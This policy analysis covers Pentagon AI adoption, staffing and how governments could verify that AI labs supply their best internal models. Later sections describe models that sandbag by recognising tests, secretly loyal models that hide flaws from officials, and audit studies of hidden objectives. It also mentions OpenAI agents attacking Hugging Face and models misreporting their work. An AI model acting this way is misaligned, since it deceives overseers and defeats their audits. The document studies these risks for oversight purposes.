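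Audits and inventories don't show whether the Pentagon usually meets the target. Its officials told GAO that they had 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, but the count doesn't show which model each use relies on or how soon that model arrived. Even the counts may be unreliable, since GAO told 15 agencies in an older review to correct their AI inventories. On the public evidence, the Pentagon can deliver a new model for unclassified work in about two months, but it has not shown that it can regularly do so in one month.

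### Users and results

The Pentagon had 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). By late September, more than two million of the roughly three million people with access to the GenAI.mil platform had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026).

Most people who have tried GenAI.mil seem to have used it lightly, at least at first. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2026), counted over 1.6 million people who had ever used the platform by June and "tens of millions" of prompts in its first six months. Even if that meant 99 million prompts, the average would be about 62 per person, or fewer than three a week. Regular users must have averaged more, since many of the 1.6 million joined late or tried the platform once.

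The department's examples of results are more impressive. Someone at Navy Recruiting Command used Gemini to build a personnel database in three months instead of several years, and a laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency cut the time needed to draft certain contract documents from weeks to hours. But Pentagon officials chose these examples, so they may be far better than the typical result.

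Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. People still have to review the code, decide what to release and persuade others to use it.

An agency could get worse results than these developers because they can usually release a program without a government security authorisation. In network defence, though, an agency could outperform them because it doesn't have to find customers for its repairs. British government staff, for example, patched the flaws found at their government's hackathons.

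CISA can also order civilian agencies to act. In June it was preparing a binding directive on AI-enabled cyber threats, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). But hospitals and power companies could ignore its advice, in which case its extra findings would do little good.

The research is a weaker guide to other government work. Demirer and his co-authors studied software development, and He and co-authors (July 2026) followed 802 developers. The work of military planners and intelligence analysts is harder to count and check, so researchers would find it harder to tell whether AI had improved it.

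### Hiring, secondees and reserves

All five agencies in GAO's review of AI purchases said they had too little access to technical experts. Veterans Affairs officials struggled to set criteria for comparing bids. CISA officials said a shortage of data scientists and cybersecurity experts had delayed the acquisition of a system that detects unusual network activity.

The Pentagon has been cutting staff while trying to recruit AI specialists. It eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, about 10% of the total, and froze hiring, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. In June 2026 the White House used Section 5(a) of NSPM-11 to direct agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities to recruit AI specialists faster. These authorities may narrow the gap between government and lab salaries but are unlikely to close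 it.

The Pentagon may not know how many AI specialists it has lost. GAO found in 2023 that the department couldn't fully identify its AI workforce. In October 2026, GAO was still asking Congress to have the department assign someone to do this and set a timetable, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026).

The shortage also affects oversight. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Its working council, where Pentagon offices discuss problems with AI, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

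CAISI has little money for people or computing power. If each employee cost $250,000 a year (an invented figure), its $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and no computing. In a June 2026 commentary on OpenAI's proposed federal law, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the law's mandatory testing would constrain labs only as far as CAISI had the capacity to keep up. She also notes that the government lacks the labs' testing methods and talent.

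Labs could lend agencies some of the experts they lack, as Anthropic reportedly did for the NSA. These secondees already know the model's quirks, which agency staff might need months to learn. But they also learn which weaknesses the agency hasn't fixed, and then return to a company whose executives the guarantee may be meant to restrain. They may also favour their employer's products without meaning to. Government employees have a similar conflict of interest if they hope to work for a lab later.

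An agency could get much of the benefit by having secondees train its staff and build tools on dummy software, with the secondees leaving before the agency connects the model to its own networks. Without their help, the agency would have to rely on fault reports when the model misbehaved on a real system.

NSPM-11 also calls for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. Section 5(b) required the government's personnel office only to "initiate efforts" to establish it by 3 October. A reserve would help agencies handle the sudden rush of work when a new model arrives. An agency with 10 reviewers could check its backlog of suspected flaws in a sixth of the time if it had another 50 who were equally good.

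But reservists would be equally good only if they already had clearances and knew the agency's systems, so the agency should bring them in for regular exercises. Another problem is that many of the best candidates work for the labs. The Army faced this in June 2025 when it made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including one from OpenAI and one from Meta. A reserve meant to help check lab insiders should draw mainly on universities, security companies and former lab staff who no longer own shares in the labs.

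### Whether AI agents will replace expert users

Better AI agents may make many of these experts unnecessary. GenAI.mil already has a tool that lets people build agents by describing them in ordinary language, and users had built more than 100,000 with it by late April. A more capable model might connect the data, draft the security paperwork and check its own findings, so that an official would only have to ask for a safer network.

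The Army's experience partly supports this. An agent cut a cyber task at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15, according to the captain whose team built it. But his team of specialists had fitted the agent to the soldiers' work by building it in a tent beside them, and relied on trained "champions" to spread it to other units. A future model might be able to interview the soldiers and build the agent itself, which would replace part of the captain's team.

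More capable agents won't necessarily shorten the wait for human decisions. Even at Anthropic, whose staff are about as expert as users can be, agents spent most of their session time waiting for people. A faster agent would finish its part sooner and then wait for the same approval. An agency could let agents act without approval, but then it would have to accept their mistakes on live systems.

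Experts are hardest to replace when an agency has reason to distrust the model. If a model like GPT-6.1 Astra misreported what it had done, an official who can't read the logs would probably not notice. A second model from another lab could help check the first, but someone would still have to decide which was right when they disagreed. In its August 2026 AI strategy, GAO keeps people in charge of critical decisions because it holds that AI can't replace first-hand evidence and direct observation.

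An agency will therefore probably need fewer people to build tools and connect data as models improve. It will still need a small group of people who know its systems well enough to tell a real flaw from a convincing false alarm and have the authority to act on what they find. These people take years to train, so the agency should start hiring them before it has a right to any lab's internal model.

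## Checking that the guarantee is kept

Even if an agency has a legal right to a lab's best internal model and staff who can use it, it still relies on the lab to hand over the right one. Officials need to know whether the model they have is the best one the lab is using, and whether they can trust it. They need to check these separately, because a lab could honestly share the model its own staff use, and that model could still be secretly loyal to the lab's chief executive.

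### Is it the lab's best model?

If officials have their own copy of the weights, they can start by comparing its fingerprint with that of the lab's copy. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the whole file, using the kind of function that exposes tampering with log entries. If the fingerprints match, the files are almost certainly identical. An inspector should watch the lab calculate its fingerprint on the machines that serve its staff, because the lab could otherwise use a spare copy of the file it delivered. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because labs often round the weights to make a model cheaper to run, and changing a single weight changes the whole fingerprint.

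An agency that uses the lab's servers has no weights file to compare, but it can run the same tests on its own version and on the one lab staff use. The tests also show whether staff have better prompts and tools around the same weights. The agency needs many test tasks to detect a small difference. Suppose the lab's version solves 60% of 1,000 tasks and the agency's solves 56%. If the two were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. With 10,000 tasks, chance would almost never produce such a gap.

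A lab that had given the agency a weaker model could hide the gap by training its internal model to do badly whenever it recognised a test. Models can already recognise some tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes a 2025 model that challenged its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time, and generally behaved unusually well when it noticed a test. That model was not hiding its skill, but a lab could train one to use the same ability to do so.

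*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could catch models that deliberately underperform. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones they were. Further training on one correct example consistently restored the underperforming models' full performance, though it sometimes improved honest models too. Inspectors should therefore have the right to train the lab's copy a little before they compare it with the agency's.

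Neither check finds a model that the lab never mentions. But a hidden model has to run on somebody's chips, so auditors can look for computing power that they can't match to the lab's records. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips that each produce 100 tokens a second, and the auditors can account for 97% of them. The other 3,000 chips could run about 10,800 agents that each write 100,000 tokens an hour. The auditors would have to account for all but about 28 chips to rule out even 100 hidden agents. An audit can therefore detect a large number of hidden agents but would probably miss a model that five executives use for a few hours a week.

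Training is easier to spot, because a frontier training run uses many chips for weeks. Auditors could list every large run, check the list against bills from cloud companies and electricity suppliers, and ask what became of each model. They could still miss it if executives trained a known model a little further, for example to make it better at hacking, because this takes little compute.

METR's investigation at Anthropic, which dated the training of three unreleased models, shows that a lab can give outsiders such a list. But The Indian Express notes that METR knew the models by code names different from those used inside the company. An auditor needs the internal names to search staff messages and usage logs for models that aren't on the list.

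Regular reports, such as the monthly ones that the America First Policy Institute suggests, cost less than audits, but the lab writes them. In September, Amodei admitted that Anthropic's own risk reports have this weakness: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (highlighted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). One of those reports argued in February that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on some non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk may still have been low.

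The information Stix and colleagues want labs to share with agencies would be ready before staff start using a model, so auditors could compare a dated statement with the usage logs. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime in the United States, so an executive who had to sign a statement that the lab had no better model would personally risk prosecution by hiding one.

### Evaluators inside the labs

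Outsiders who work inside a lab are more likely to notice what its reports leave out. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators employee-level access. The evaluators should be able to report incidents, examine models' alignment during training and assess whether the company follows its safety practices, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

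Outside evaluators have started work at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment, except about a few protected subjects, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

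OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their assignments, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
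| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks | One training run in the first phase |
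| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

As of early December, it is unclear whether any of OpenAI's four has begun its new assessment.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

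Neither company's evaluators are known to be required to report to a government or to look for models that the lab has concealed. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for the state. OpenAI says its assessments support its commitments under the White House accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), but that accord is voluntary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators. Such a law could add both duties and let officials with clearances read what the lab removes from the public version.

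The labs also choose their evaluators. METR refuses payment for its work, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR accepts access and tokens from the labs, which it also uses in its own research. A lab could withdraw both from an evaluator that embarrassed it. Public funding and a right of entry would reduce this dependence, though an administration plotting with a lab could cut the funding.

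Access is of limited use without time to examine the evidence. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at the company and relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse the records. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said these analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Evaluators who had to search a whole lab for a hidden model would probably have the same trouble.

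A whistleblower could tell officials that the model exists. If each person who knows about it has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 92% if 50 people know but only 23% if five do.

OpenAI's rules make such a report harder. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The company also recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, the researchers' colleagues may now be more cautious. A guarantee should give employees an explicit right to report a concealed model directly to the agency or to the congressional office. Laws that protect only warnings about catastrophic danger might not cover such a report, since a concealed model isn't necessarily dangerous.

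### Can officials trust the model?

A lab could pass all of these checks and still supply a model that works for the people it is supposed to restrain. Suppose the army's communications have 100 flaws and officials ask the model to find them. A model secretly loyal to the lab's chief executive could report 95 and leave out the five he plans to use. The fingerprints would still match, and the army would believe the search had succeeded.

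Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the most likely source of secret loyalties, although government officials or foreign adversaries might also introduce them. Once AI systems do a lab's research, each generation of models loyal to the chief executive could make the next one loyal too, without anyone else knowing. Auditors who examined only the newest model's training might therefore miss the origin of the loyalty, which could be several models back.

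Researchers have tested audits by building models with hidden aims and asking other people to find those aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and co-authors (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders that labs use in training, even when this made its answers worse. They told it about 52 invented biases in those graders, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the aim, and the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

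This experiment is too small to give a reliable success rate, but it suggests that an agency needs more than the ability to query a model. An agency that uses the lab's servers, or holds an encrypted copy, is in much the same position as the team that failed. To do better, it would need auditors to examine the weights and training data at the lab.

AI agents can do some of this work, though not yet reliably. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that investigated the model Marks and colleagues built. The agent found the hidden aim in 13% of its attempts, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%.

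Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) extended these tests in *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked directly, and those trained more strongly against disclosure were harder to audit. A plotter at a lab would have a strong reason to train a model this way.

Auditors can learn more by examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Transformer reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise artificial situations, the model mentioned tests less often and in some cases behaved worse. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising tests.

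Officials should therefore become only a little less suspicious after a clean audit. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that a model has a secret loyalty, and that an audit would catch 42% of disloyal models and never accuse a loyal one. After a clean audit, the chance would still be about 3%. Even this may be too optimistic, because researchers made the models in these experiments to study detection. An insider with a frontier lab's resources could work much harder to hide the loyalty.

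### Using several labs' models

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. In the example of the army's communications, suppose an honest model from a second lab has an 80% chance of finding each of the five flaws the first model concealed. The second model would miss one flaw on average, and an equally good model from a third lab would reduce this to 0.2. Officials could also investigate why the first model missed flaws that the others found easily.

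More suppliers also mean more people who might tamper with a model. If each of three labs' models independently had a 5% chance of a secret loyalty, the chance that all three did would be one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one did would be 14%. The agency should let several models search its software and check one another's repairs, because one uncompromised model may be enough to expose a concealed flaw. But it should let none of them change a live system alone, because if each model holds passwords to live systems, one compromised model is enough to do serious damage.

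The labs' models learn from much of the same text, and some learn from other models' answers, so they may accidentally miss the same flaws. They are much less likely to share a loyalty that someone built in deliberately. Using several suppliers is probably the best available protection against a secret loyalty, as long as the labs are close enough in ability to check one another. It costs more than using one supplier, and the agency has to approve and guard several models.

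### Signs that a guarantee has become nominal

Officials and legislators should suspect that a guarantee exists only on paper if:

- the lab publishes results that the agency can't reproduce with its own copy and as much computing power;
- the lab has finished two large training runs since it last delivered a model;
- auditors can't account for a growing share of the lab's chips;
- evaluators need the lab's permission to speak to an employee, or the lab redacts its list of models;
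- the agency has had the model for months but hasn't repaired anything with it;
- audits always come back clean, even after officials slip in a test model with a known hidden aim;
- every model that guards the agency's networks comes from the same lab.
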